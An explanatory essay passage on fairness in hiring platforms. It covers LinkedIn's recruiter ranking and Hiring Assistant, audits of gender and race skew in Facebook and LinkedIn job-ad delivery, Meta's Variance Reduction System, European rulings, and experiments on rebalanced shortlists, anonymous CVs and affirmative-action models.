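### Five per cent of sessions for people the model hardly knows

Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues propose setting aside 5% of sessions for people whom the model can't yet assess. This is a form of exploration, a standard technique in which a system sometimes tries options it is unsure about to learn from the results. When some of these people do well, their results enter the training data and the model starts to recommend them outside the reserved sessions.

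Exploration causes only a modest loss of successful recommendations. Suppose a usual recommendation succeeds 30% of the time and an exploratory one 20% of the time. Over 10,000 sessions with one recommendation each, exploring in 500 of them loses 50 successes out of 3,000, or 1.7%. Unlike reordering, exploration also reduces the need for further exploration over time, and it needs no target for the proportion of women, because the results determine that proportion.

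The researchers illustrate this with a member whose recommended connections are 75% men and 25% women. They hope exploration could shift the split to 65/35 or better, and stress that women could gain without men losing. If the recommendations grow from 75 men and 25 women to 75 men and 40 women, women's share rises to about 35%. This works for connections because the total can grow, but a recruiter's first page has only 25 places, so each person added to it pushes someone else off.

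Exploration can also stall. If the split settles at 70/30, the engineers can't tell whether that is the true proportion or whether the model is too simple to learn what predicts success in the smaller group. One remedy the researchers mention is to account for the uncertainty of each estimate. For example, two people might each have an estimated 10% chance of success, one based on 1,000 past recommendations and the other on ten. The plausible range reaches about 12% for the first and about 29% for the second, so a system that ranks by the top of the range would recommend the second person first. The researchers also suggest raising a group's scores gradually and checking afterwards whether the results justify it.

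All of this was a proposal, and the paper's chart of its effects is hypothetical.

### When an agent runs the search

These measures assume that a recruiter types in the search and reads the list. LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant agent now does much of that work. It drafts job descriptions from rough notes, finds candidates and follows up with them, according to Tech.co's *What Is LinkedIn Hiring Assistant?* DeRose (2025) reported in *LinkedIn’s First Agent, Hiring Assistant, Expands Availability Globally After First Year* that LinkedIn made it available worldwide in September 2025.

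LinkedIn released a second version of its hiring agent on 30 September 2026. *LinkedIn updates its AI-powered hiring bot* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes the company's description of the agent's memory. If a recruiter asks for a product manager and has previously hired mid-level people who work in retail and live nearby, the agent now favors similar candidates. It also shows how receptive a candidate may be, based on their activity on the platform and replies to earlier messages.

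Criteria based on past hires can carry an old barrier into the candidate pool, and reordering the pool can't remove it. Suppose the three remembered preferences keep 40 of the 80 men but only 5 of the 20 women. Women's share of the pool falls from 20% to 11%, and the target falls with it, so the ranking guarantees a woman in the top nine instead of the top five. Skew stays close to zero because it is measured against the lower target. A nudge could have the opposite effect if the agent widened searches as readily as it narrows them.

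Shorter lists also weaken the guarantee. If recruiters review 62% fewer profiles, as LinkedIn claims, someone who used to read 25 profiles now reads nine or ten. With a 20% target, a list of 25 must include five women, but a list of nine needs to include only one.

It is unclear whether LinkedIn's reordering applies to the agent's choices. According to IBM, LinkedIn has said it will work to reduce bias in the tool. Hilke Schellmann, a journalist who has written a book on hiring algorithms, told IBM that users need to know which skills and keywords the agent infers from a job description. In the example, the three inferred preferences removed 15 of the 20 women before ranking began.

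## What is fair when the system recommends jobs to people?

A woman left out of a recruiter's search results can still get the job if she sees the vacancy and applies. Platforms also influence which vacancies she sees, through the jobs they recommend and the job ads that employers pay them to show.

Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues treat job recommendations as the easier case because a platform can recommend one vacancy to any number of members. They therefore ask only for a minimum quality of service for every group.

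A platform can meet that standard and still steer men and women toward different jobs. Suppose a man and a woman have the same science degree. The system shows him three engineering jobs and her three laboratory assistant jobs, and each of them applies for the first and third. Both lists score 0.92 on NDCG, so by that measure the system serves them equally well, even if the engineering jobs pay twice as much.

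### Why a view of a job ad can be scarce

A platform can show a vacancy to any number of people, but usually only one gets the job. If 1,000 people see it and 50 apply, each applicant has on average a 2% chance. If the platform shows it to another 1,000 similar people, the chance falls to 1%. Applicants in the first group are then worse off, although they can still see the vacancy.

Employers' budgets also limit the number of views an ad gets. An employer with $50 to spend on views that cost one cent each gets 5,000 views, and a view that goes to a man can't go to a woman. The price of a view varies from person to person, because Facebook holds an auction each time it has space to show someone an ad, and advertisers bid more for some people than for others.

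Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, measured how an ad's budget affects who sees it by running identical ads for the same target audience with different budgets. The people reached were more than 55% male when the budget was very low and less than 45% male when it was high. An employer who spends little may therefore reach a smaller share of women without choosing to.

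### Does a click show what someone wants?

Even without a budget limit, a platform must decide which job to show first, and it often picks the one the person is most likely to click on. Suppose 2% of women click on an engineering ad and 2.5% on a nursing ad, while 4% of men click on the engineering ad and 1% on the nursing ad. If the system knows little else about people, it shows every woman the nursing ad and every man the engineering ad. Among 1,000 women, the nursing ad would get only five more clicks than the engineering ad (25 versus 20), but all 1,000 women are shown the nursing ad.

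The system may seem to respect women's preferences, but it has acted on an average that those 20 women don't share.

Under equal treatment, the system should assess each woman on her own record, such as her training, searches and past applications. A woman with a 4% chance of clicking on the engineering ad should see it as often as a man with the same chance. To check this, engineers need to know whether the predictions are accurate for women who would like engineering. If the system has rarely shown women such ads, it has few clicks to learn from, and engineers would have to show some women the ads as an experiment. Once the predictions are accurate, equal treatment is satisfied even though fewer women than men will see the ad.

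Equity requires asking why only 2% of women click. They may prefer other work. They may also have been discouraged at school, expect a hostile workplace, or dislike an ad that pictures only men. If a barrier explains the gap, equity calls for showing women the ad more often than their clicks justify. To decide how often, the platform would need to know how women would respond without the barrier, which it can't learn from its click records. It could learn part of the answer by changing the wording or picture and seeing whether the gap shrinks, or by asking members what work they want.

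The two possible mistakes also do unequal harm. An unwanted ad wastes a few seconds, whereas a missed one can deprive someone of a career. This favours showing jobs widely even when nobody knows the cause of the gap. But if the engineering ad replaced the nursing ad, 25 women would miss a job ad they would have clicked on, so showing a mix of both makes more sense.

People can't easily correct the system's guesses. Ali and colleagues point out that Facebook users could delete some of the interests the company had inferred about them, but not an inference that they lacked an interest. Someone whom Facebook judged uninterested in lumber work would never learn which ads they had missed, whereas a newspaper reader can look through all the ads.

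### Who sees the job ads

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, tested several explanations for such gaps with a real campaign. Working with a website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, they ran the same Facebook ad for it in 191 countries. The ad targeted men and women over 18. The website bid at most $0.20 per click, but raised its bid to as much as $0.60 in 29 countries where the ad had reached too few people.

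Facebook showed the ad to over 20% more men than women, and the gap was especially wide among people in their prime working years. Women's preferences didn't explain the gap, since women who saw the ad were more likely than men to click on it. Local culture didn't explain it either, because the gap was unrelated to a country's record on women's education, employment and equality.

Price was the better explanation for why the careers ad reached more men. Women cost more to reach, probably because they make many household purchases and retailers bid heavily for them. Data from an online retailer showed that women who clicked on an ad were more likely to buy something than men who did. An algorithm that optimizes for cheap views will therefore show a careers ad to more men, even if nobody intends that. Similar campaigns on three other advertising platforms also reached more men.

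The click figures are limited because they cover only the women to whom Facebook chose to show the ad, who may have been more interested in it than women in general. The ad also offered information about careers rather than a particular job.

The researchers tried to buy separate campaigns for women and men so that equal numbers would see the ad. The platform refused because US law doesn't allow advertisers to aim a job ad at one gender. The rule that stops employers from excluding women therefore also kept the researchers from balancing the ad's audience.

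Ali and colleagues ruled out price as an explanation by running ads for eleven kinds of job at the same time, with the same target audience and bidding strategy, so that every ad faced the same rival advertisers. They used five pictures for each job, one each of a Black man, a Black woman, a White man and a White woman, and one with no people. In the most extreme cases, the people reached were 90% male and 72% White for lumber ads, 85% female for supermarket cashier ads, and 75% Black for taxi ads.

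They also tested whether the skew came from users' responses to an ad. They took pictures that would stereotypically interest men or women and made them 98% transparent, so people saw a blank white square but the image data remained in the file. When the ads targeted all US users, the audience was 58% male for the invisible "male" pictures and 44% male for the "female" ones. Users couldn't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have classified the images and predicted who would be interested. Those predictions may still reflect clicks on earlier ads, so the test doesn't settle whether the skew reflects users' preferences.

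### Jobs that need the same skills

Facebook could reply that more men than women are qualified for lumber work. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) tested that defence in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* by advertising pairs of real jobs that need similar skills but where one employer, or its industry, has far more women than the other.

| Job | More men | More women |
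|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers are men) | Instacart (over half of drivers are women) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff are women) | Netflix (35% of technical staff are women) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (women hold 17.9% of sales jobs at car dealers) | Reeds Jewelers (women hold 62% at jewellers) |

If a platform responds only to qualifications, both ads in a pair should reach about the same share of women. In February 2021 the researchers ran each pair on Facebook and LinkedIn, with a budget of $50 per ad and three audiences drawn from North Carolina's voter records. LinkedIn doesn't report viewers' gender, so they built each audience from men in half of the state's counties and women in the other half, then inferred viewers' gender from their location.

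On Facebook, the ad for the employer with more women reached a larger share of women in all nine trials. On LinkedIn, eight of the nine trials showed no significant difference. The ninth, for sales jobs, was barely significant, and the paper is inconsistent about which ad reached more women.

LinkedIn's result is reassuring but doesn't rule out a small skew. In one trial, among the views whose location LinkedIn reported, women accounted for 54% for the Instacart ad and 49% for the Domino's ad. With about 450 such views per ad, a gap has to be about 6.5 percentage points to be statistically significant. LinkedIn also hid the location of 31% to 44% of the views.

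Imana and colleagues also tested whether employers cause the skew by telling Facebook to find people likely to act on the ad. When the researchers told it to reach as many people as possible instead, the gaps shrank, but at least two of the three trials for each kind of job still showed a significant skew. They conclude that Facebook is responsible for the remaining skew.

The design rules out differences in qualifications but not in preferences. For example, women may prefer Instacart's working arrangements. If so, Facebook's predictions could be accurate and satisfy equal treatment in LinkedIn's sense, while a woman who wanted to drive for Domino's would still be less likely to see the ad.

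Later tests in other countries found similar patterns on Facebook. AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit, replicated Ali and colleagues' findings with European users in 2020. The campaign group Global Witness ran job ads in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa. According to the US television station KVIA, ads for mechanics went mostly to men and ads for preschool teachers mostly to women.

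### How Meta adjusts the audience of an ad

Meta now corrects the audiences of some ads while they are running. It built the Variance Reduction System (VRS) to do this as part of a June 2022 settlement with the US government over housing ads. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)* lists the terms. Meta also paid the maximum penalty of $115,054, stopped using a tool called "Special Ad Audience" for housing ads, and agreed to remove targeting options related to protected characteristics.

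Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how VRS works. It starts when an advertiser labels an ad as housing, employment or credit. Meta then works out the eligible audience, which is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on its platforms in the past 30 days. It compares each group's share of that audience's ad views with the group's share of views of this ad:

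eligible share = group's views of all ads ÷ eligible audience's views of all ads

delivered share = group's views of this ad ÷ everyone's views of this ad

variance = ½ × sum over groups of | eligible share − delivered share |

Suppose women account for 50% of the eligible audience's ad views but only 300 of the first 1,000 views of a warehouse job ad. The variance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2), or 20%, so Meta would have to move a fifth of the views from men to women to eliminate it. Meta takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surname and ZIP code.

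The system then changes the advertiser's bids. In each auction, the ad with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated chance of a response + quality score

Suppose the warehouse employer's bid for a particular woman is 5, her estimated chance of responding is 0.02, and the ad's quality score is 0.02. The ad's total value is 5 × 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.12, so it loses to a shampoo ad worth 0.14. If VRS multiplies the bid by 1.3, the value rises to 0.15 and she sees the job ad. VRS repeats the measurement as the ad runs and raises or lowers bids to bring the two shares together.

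The program that makes these adjustments uses a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest measurement of variance to predict which change will reduce the gap. It doesn't receive anyone's gender or race, but the summary must carry some information related to gender, or the changes couldn't affect the mix.

Like LinkedIn's reordering of recruiter searches, VRS matches a group's share of the results to its share of a pool. If women respond less often to warehouse ads, VRS offsets the difference whatever its cause, on the principle that eligible women should get their share of the views. Meta's 2021 framework left such choices of principle to product and policy staff, but a legal settlement decided this one for housing ads.

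### Does the correction work for job ads?

The settlement sets required results only for housing ads. Of those with at least 1,000 views, 91.7% must have a variance of 10% or less for gender, and 81% must meet the same limit for race. Guidehouse, a reviewer that Meta pays and the Justice Department must approve, checks the figures every four months. It uses totals that Meta supplies and doesn't run its own test ads.

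Imana and colleagues ran such tests with 36 pairs of identical ads, with a budget of $20 each, and labelled one ad in each pair as housing to switch VRS on. Without VRS, variance by race exceeded 10% in all 18 pairs that tested race. With VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The auditors couldn't see each group's true share of the eligible audience, so they estimated it by averaging the results of the ads with VRS, which makes those ads look closer to the target. Still, with VRS, ads for golf and for a hair product, which tend to draw different audiences, ended up with a similar racial mix.

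Meta has voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit ads, but it has published no targets for them, and the correction appears much weaker than for housing ads. The auditors ran the hair-product ad under each label. Black users made up 60–65% of its audience without VRS, 55–60% with the job or credit label, and 43–44% with the housing label. The test used only one ad, which wasn't a real job ad, but the result was consistent across three audiences.

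With the VRS correction on, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the price of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. In four of the six comparisons that used the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of it. Philosophers and computer scientists call this levelling down, which means narrowing a gap by making some people worse off and no one better off.

The auditors found that the lower reach under VRS was avoidable. They divided a $20 budget equally between four campaigns, for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. In the vast majority of trials, these campaigns reached more people in every group than a single campaign with VRS. Job advertisers can't do this themselves, because Meta limits their targeting, but Meta could do it for them. The auditors also suggest letting users switch off relevance predictions for ads about jobs, housing and credit.

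The settlement's measure also has gaps. It counts views, not people, so an ad that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times has no variance by gender by this measure. It also counts small and large ads equally. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of views. If housing ads follow the same pattern, Meta could meet the target for race while leaving most views uncorrected, though the auditors don't show that Meta does this.

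Court oversight was due to last through 27 June 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. It is unclear whether Meta has changed the system since then. The end of oversight matters less for job ads, because Meta never had binding targets for them.

### What the Dutch and French equality bodies found

On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by gender in showing job ads to Dutch Facebook users (MediaLaws, *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*). Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights foundation, had brought their evidence to the institute. It found that the algorithm reinforced stereotypes by mainly showing women "typically female professions" (Dotto, 2025,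 *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*).

The ruling depended partly on who had the burden of proof. KVIA reports that Meta failed to show that its algorithm does not discriminate, and that the institute said Facebook must revise it. Outsiders can show that women and men see different jobs, but only Meta has the data to investigate why. Requiring Meta to explain the difference is therefore one way to deal with uncertainty about clicks.

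On 10 October 2025, the Défenseur des droits, France's equality body, found that Facebook's system for distributing job ads "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender" and called this indirect discrimination (quoted in HRD, *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*). Meta rejected the decision (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025).

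### Checking whether a product change widens inequality

Job seekers can also lose out through changes that have nothing to do with ranking jobs. In March 2020 LinkedIn said it had begun testing every change to its site for effects on inequality. *LinkedIn tries to improve equality across its site* (Kahn, 2020) describes the method, which Guillaume Saint-Jacques helped introduce. Saint-Jacques also co-authored the outcome test for ranked lists.

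Like most internet companies, LinkedIn tries out a change on some users and compares them with a control group. Usually the company compares averages. LinkedIn also calculates the Atkinson index, which economists use to measure income inequality, and applies it to figures such as the number of jobs the site recommends to each member. One common version of the index is:

Atkinson index = 1 − ( geometric mean ÷ ordinary mean )

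The index is zero when everyone has the same amount and rises as the amounts spread apart. Suppose four members each get 10 job recommendations a week, and after a redesign two of them get 5 and two get 15. The average is still 10, so a test that compares averages shows no effect, but the geometric mean has fallen from 10 to 8.7 and the index has risen from 0 to 0.13.

LinkedIn found that many changes to its site affected inequality among members without changing the average. Making the site faster and more reliable, especially for people with slow connections, improved many of its equality measures. So did notifying less active members about new features. Even changes that seem neutral, such as a new background colour or a different way to reset a password, can affect some members more than others.

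The method doesn't need data on gender or race, which LinkedIn lacks for many members. LinkedIn looks at whether members with few connections or little activity fall further behind. Saint-Jacques said these members often come from poorer backgrounds, so helping them may also reduce inequality by income and perhaps by race.

But the index measures inequality between individuals, not between groups. If the two members who now get five recommendations are both women and the other two are men, the redesign has opened a gender gap. If each pair contains one woman and one man, there is no gap, but the index is 0.13 in both cases. LinkedIn therefore also compares women and men directly where it has the data. Counting recommendations also leaves out which jobs they are for.

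Product managers must consider how a change affects inequality, but they may go ahead even if the result is poor. For example, they could launch a feature that helps prominent business leaders who post a lot and puts members with few connections at a disadvantage. Saint-Jacques said that in such a case the company would at least have discussed the trade-off and looked for ways to soften it.

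## Do these corrections change who gets hired?

Platforms can change which candidates recruiters see and which vacancies job seekers see, but in most cases a person still decides whom to interview and hire. That person may pass over the women whom a rebalanced list has moved up, or might have chosen them without the rebalancing.

### How much employers discriminate

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, found a penalty for distinctively Black names in an experiment on 108 of the largest US companies. They picked up to 125 entry-level vacancies per company, each in a different county, and sent each vacancy four pairs of invented applications, with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively White name in each pair.

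The companies contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. They contacted about 23% of the applicants with Black names and 25% of those with White names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. The names alone caused this gap, but it would easily pass the four-fifths rule because the rate for Black names is 92% of the rate for White names.

Companies also differed widely around this average. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method expected to be wrong about roughly one of them. Women and men did equally well on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The gaps were similar whichever outside firm ran a company's application site, which suggests that screening software did not cause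 them.

This unevenness limits what a platform can do. A rule that reorders every recruiter's list in the same way helps applicants equally at a company that treats everyone alike and at one that rejects Black applicants, and the second company can still reject them. The experiment also stops at the first contact, so it doesn't show who would have got the job.

### Choosing from a rebalanced list

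Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, tested how people choose from a list that LinkedIn's DetGreedy algorithm has reordered. They took three lists of ten workers from TaskRabbit, a website where people hire help for odd jobs. Each list had seven men and three women, with the women mostly near the bottom. The researchers asked 1,079 online workers to act as employers and choose four of the ten, in order of preference, for each of three jobs.

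Some participants saw the workers in TaskRabbit's order and some in random order. Others saw the order that DetGreedy produced with a target of 42% women, which put the three women second, fourth and sixth. The table shows women's share of the participants' choices.

| Job | Choices counted | TaskRabbit's order | Random order | Rebalanced order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving help | First only | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
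| Moving help | All four | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | First only | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| Event staffing | All four | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping | First only | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Shopping | All four | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

Rebalancing had a large effect on first choices but a small one on the full set of four, probably because someone who needs four people from a list of ten looks further down it anyway. Random order alone produced much of the gain, so part of the benefit came from undoing TaskRabbit's ranking.

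The effect also depended on the women's records. In one list, the women had completed far fewer tasks than most of the men, and rebalancing raised their share of the four choices for moving jobs only from 16.5% to 18.4%. In another, nobody had much experience, and women's share for the same job rose from 11.9% to 21.6%. In the third, where the women's records were as good as the men's or better, participants already chose women about half the time for event staffing, and rebalancing made no clear difference (49.2% before and 46.9% after). Each of these figures comes from only about 60 people, so the differences between lists are less certain than the totals in the table.

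Moving jobs were the hardest to correct. Participants were less likely to choose a woman for moving than for event staffing, even after the researchers accounted for her record and her place in the list. The researchers also swapped the genders, so that each list had three men and seven women. Men then received 30.9% of the choices from the rebalanced list for moving jobs, compared with 27.6% for event staffing and 28.7% for shopping.

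About one in eight of the participants whose written explanations the researchers sampled said they had tried to balance women and men. A few said they had favoured one gender for one job and made up for it in another. A platform that rebalances a list for people like these may be repeating a correction they already make.

Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *What You See Is What You Get?*, removed differences in records. They wrote eight similar biographies for each of 14 occupations and assigned women's and men's names to them at random. Participants, also online workers, ranked the best four to recommend to a friend. They saw two, four or six women among the eight, depending on their group.

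When half of the names on the list were women's, participants showed no significant gender preference in ten of the 14 occupations. Women made up 50% of the plumbers they picked, although only 3.5% of plumbers in the US are women. They made up 47% of the orthopaedic surgeons picked, compared with 5.3% of the profession. In several occupations, including software engineering, participants' choices also followed the gender mix of the list when it was a quarter or three-quarters female. Where people have no gender preference, the mix of the list therefore largely determines the mix of people they recommend.

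In four occupations, balanced lists did not lead to balanced choices. Women made up 60% of the obstetrician-gynaecologists and 58% of the nannies whom participants picked. For obstetrician-gynaecologists, 16 out of 100 participants picked four women, compared with the one or two expected by chance. Showing fewer women did not remove this preference, which came mostly from female participants. Participants slightly preferred men as urologists and dermatologists, with women making up 47% and 45% of their picks. Where male and female participants had opposite biases, an even total could hide both. None of the four preferences was statistically significant among first choices alone, whereas in the TaskRabbit experiment the order of the list mattered most for the first choice.

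The two experiments had different results because Peng and colleagues made the candidates equally qualified. Rebalancing worked well when participants had no reason to prefer any candidate, and less well when the women's records looked weaker, as they often will if past barriers kept women from gaining experience. The participants were not recruiters, and no one was hired. All ten workers in the TaskRabbit experiment fitted on one page, but a recruiter with hundreds of results may never see the later pages, so position, and therefore rebalancing, could matter more in real searches.

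### Hiding the name

Hiding names seems a simpler remedy, because employers can't discriminate against names they don't see. The French public employment service tested it in eight départements. The sample was 598 job offers and 1,268 candidates, according to *Discrimination à l'embauche et CV Anonymes, en France*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs policy trials. Firms could refuse to take part, and those that agreed were randomly assigned to receive CVs with or without names.

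*Unintended Effects of Anonymous Resumes* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) found that anonymous CVs, which were meant to help minority candidates, made participating firms less likely to interview and hire them.

One explanation is that firms chose whether to join the trial. Employers well disposed towards minority candidates have little reason to refuse, while those that discriminate have more. Hiding names could therefore prevent participating firms from favouring minority candidates, but it couldn't prevent discrimination at firms that stayed out.

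The other explanation is that recruiters may judge a weak point on a CV less harshly when they suspect prejudice helped cause it. Suppose a recruiter rates applicants out of 100, interviews everyone above 50, and takes off ten points for a year without work. If an applicant's name suggests a minority background, the recruiter may suspect that other employers' prejudice explains part of the gap and take off only four. An applicant who would otherwise score 58 then gets 54 and an interview. If the CV has no name, the recruiter takes off all ten points, and the same applicant scores 48 and is rejected.

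Recruiters in this example consider group membership when they deduct less for a minority applicant's employment gap, but they aren't necessarily favouring minority applicants. If a gap really is weaker evidence of a minority applicant's ability, the smaller deduction is accurate. Recruiters therefore face the same conflict as algorithms between ignoring group membership and being equally accurate for each group.

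The trial can't show what would happen if the law required every firm to hide names. Kline and colleagues found that a minority of firms does much of the discriminating. Hiding names could prevent the most discrimination at those firms, but they are the least likely to join a voluntary scheme.

### An algorithm that looks for unfamiliar applicants

Recruiters and algorithms can both miss good applicants of a kind they have rarely seen. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tested a remedy on the records of a large US company that recruits for consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company received 88,666 applications between January 2016 and April 2019. Its recruiters rejected 95% of them on the CV alone, and about 10% of the people they interviewed were hired.

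The researchers built two models, trained them on the interviews of 2016 and 2017, and let each choose whom to interview from the later applications. The standard model picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance that the company would make an offer and the applicant would accept. The exploring model added a bonus for uncertainty, much as LinkedIn's researchers had suggested for people the model hardly knows:

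score = predicted chance of hire + 1.96 × uncertainty of the prediction

The bonus is larger for applicants whose background is rare in the records. Both models updated their predictions after every 100 applicants.

| Who chooses | Black and Hispanic share of interviews | Women's share of interviews | Interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% (estimate) |
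| Exploring model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% (estimate) |

Both models did better than the recruiters on hiring and gave women a larger share of interviews. The standard model more than halved the share going to Black and Hispanic applicants, while the exploring model more than doubled it. The exploring model was somewhat less accurate than the standard one, but by the end of the period the two were selecting equally promising applicants.

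The hiring rates for the models are estimates because the company never interviewed many of the people the models picked. Li and colleagues estimated those people's results from similar applicants who did get an interview. That would mislead if recruiters had spotted something on the CVs that the data don't record. To check, the researchers compared strict and lenient recruiters, since the company assigns applicants to recruiters at random. If recruiters were good at spotting weak applicants, the strict ones should have had better interviewees, but they didn't. Among applicants who got an interview only because they drew a lenient recruiter, the company hired 8.5% of those whom the exploring model scored highly and 6.3% of the rest. The high scorers were also more often Black or Hispanic.

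The estimates still assume that one person's chance of a job doesn't depend on who else gets an interview. If the number of vacancies is fixed, better interviewees would compete with one another, and the company might hold fewer interviews instead of hiring three times as many people.

The researchers also tested two of the corrections that platforms use. Removing race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model cut the Black and Hispanic share of interviews from 24% to 14%, which was still above the recruiters' figure, and quality fell slightly. The Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. When the model included race, being Asian counted as a common trait and earned a small bonus, but without race the model treated these applicants as people with unusual degrees and careers.

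In the other variant, the standard model had to match the mix of the applicants, and the estimated hiring rate fell to about 10%, no better than the recruiters'. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to applying the quota to each batch of 100 applicants, which forced the model to take about one Black or Hispanic applicant per batch, whether the batch contained several strong ones or none. LinkedIn's reordering draws on the whole pool for each search, so this finding doesn't directly apply to it. The finding is more relevant to employers that review applications as they arrive.

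Good results on the company's own measure don't prove that the models pick better workers, because the company's managers decide whom to hire and may be biased too. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training records had performance ratings. Among hires with ratings, those the recruiters would have favoured were less likely to get a top rating, while both models' scores had a weak positive link with ratings.

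The records also show that Black and Hispanic people were 13% of applicants and about 10% of interviewees, but under 5% of the people hired. Even a perfect correction of the shortlist would leave the drop between interview and hiring in place.

### When a reserved place improves the shortlist

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, worked out when a reserved place raises quality, though employers often object that it lowers it. They studied the Rooney Rule, which the US National Football League adopted in 2002 to require teams to interview at least one minority candidate when hiring a head coach.

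In their model, a committee chooses finalists from a majority group and a smaller group. Each applicant has a potential, and the two groups' potentials follow the same distribution:

share of people with potential of at least t = 1 / t^(1 + δ)

When δ is small, a few people have far more potential than the rest, much as a few scientists get most of the citations or a few musicians most of the sales. The committee judges the majority correctly but divides the potential of everyone in the smaller group by a number β, so if β = 2, it sees only half their potential. If it picks no one from the smaller group, the rule makes it replace its lowest-ranked finalist with that group's best member.

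The simplest case is a committee so biased that it ranks every man above every woman. Choosing two finalists from 80 men and 20 women, it picks the two best men. The rule replaces the second-best man with the best woman, so whether this improves the choice of finalists depends only on which of them is better on average. The table sets the best man's expected potential to 1.

| δ | Second-best man | Best woman | Effect of the rule on quality |
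|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.40 | Raises it |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | None |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.63 | Lowers it |

The rule raises average quality when exceptional people are far ahead of everyone else, because the best of 20 can then easily be better than the second-best of 80. In the middle row, the woman is better than the man she replaces in only 36% of cases, but the average stays the same because in those cases she tends to be much better.

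The weaker the bias, the more women there must be among the candidates for the rule to raise quality. By Kleinberg and Raghavan's formula, with δ = 1 and as many women as men, the rule raises quality when the committee sees less than about 54% of women's potential. With half as many women as men, that threshold falls to about 35%, and with a quarter as many, the rule doesn't raise quality however strong the bias is. If the rule helps with two finalists, it also helps with longer shortlists.

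The model's result depends heavily on the assumption that both groups have the same spread of potential. This assumption fits cases where a committee underrates women who are as good as the men. If past barriers have kept women from gaining skills, the best woman in the pool will usually be weaker than the model assumes, and a reserved place is less likely to raise quality. The model therefore supports the rule as a correction of biased judgement, but gives little basis for judging it as compensation for lost opportunities. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that there are other reasons to adopt it.

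*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) studies committees that judge one group less precisely, rather than more harshly. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* (2020) studies committees that choose repeatedly and may become less biased as they see what minority finalists can do.

### When preferences weaken the reason to train

The Rooney Rule model takes people's abilities as given, but in the long run, people decide whether to train based partly on whether they expect it to get them a job. The economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury model this decision in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993), and in their model a preference can either end a stereotype or preserve it.

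Employers in the model can't see who has trained, only a test result, which may be unclear. Suppose 30% of trained applicants pass clearly, 60% of untrained applicants fail clearly, and everyone else gets an unclear result. Employers want to hire anyone who is more likely than not to be trained. Training costs some people more than others, and if it raises the chance of a job by 60 percentage points, 60% of people find it worthwhile.

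Suppose employers assume that men with unclear results are trained, and hire them. Trained men then always get the job, and untrained men get it 40% of the time. Training raises a man's chance of being hired by 60 percentage points, so 60% of men train. Among men with unclear results, 72% are trained, so the employers' assumption is justified.

Suppose employers reject women with unclear results. A trained woman then gets the job 30% of the time and an untrained woman never does. Because training raises a woman's chance of being hired by only 30 percentage points, only 30% of women train. Among women with unclear results, 43% are trained, so the employers' distrust is also justified. Employers hire 76% of the men and 9% of the women, although women and men are equally able.

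Now the government requires employers to hire women at the same rate as men, which is demographic parity. There are two ways this can settle down if women are, say, 20% of applicants:

- Employers give women the benefit of the doubt as well. Training is then worth 60 points to women, 60% of them train, and employers hire 76% of them. The stereotype has gone, and so has the need for the rule.
- Employers go on expecting less of women. They hire every woman with an unclear result and a third of those who clearly fail, because turning away men to equalise the rates would cost them more. An untrained woman now gets the job 60% of the time, so training is worth only 40 points and 40% of women train. The rates are equal at 76%, but employers still correctly believe that fewer women are trained.

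Coate and Loury call the second outcome patronising. It arises because the rule makes the job easier to get without training, and it would last as long as the rule did.

LinkedIn's reordering carries less of this risk than a hiring quota. It gives each reserved place to the highest-scoring woman available, so a woman who trains can still move up relative to other women, and the recruiter can still reject her. The incentive to train would weaken if a search had nearly as many reserved places as women, since nearly all of them would then appear whatever their scores.

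Li and colleagues cite some evidence from outside the model, a 2017 study by Conrad Miller that found temporary affirmative action produced lasting gains in minority representation. Lasting gains fit the first outcome better than the second, although they could also come from employers learning where to recruit.

### What platforms have not measured

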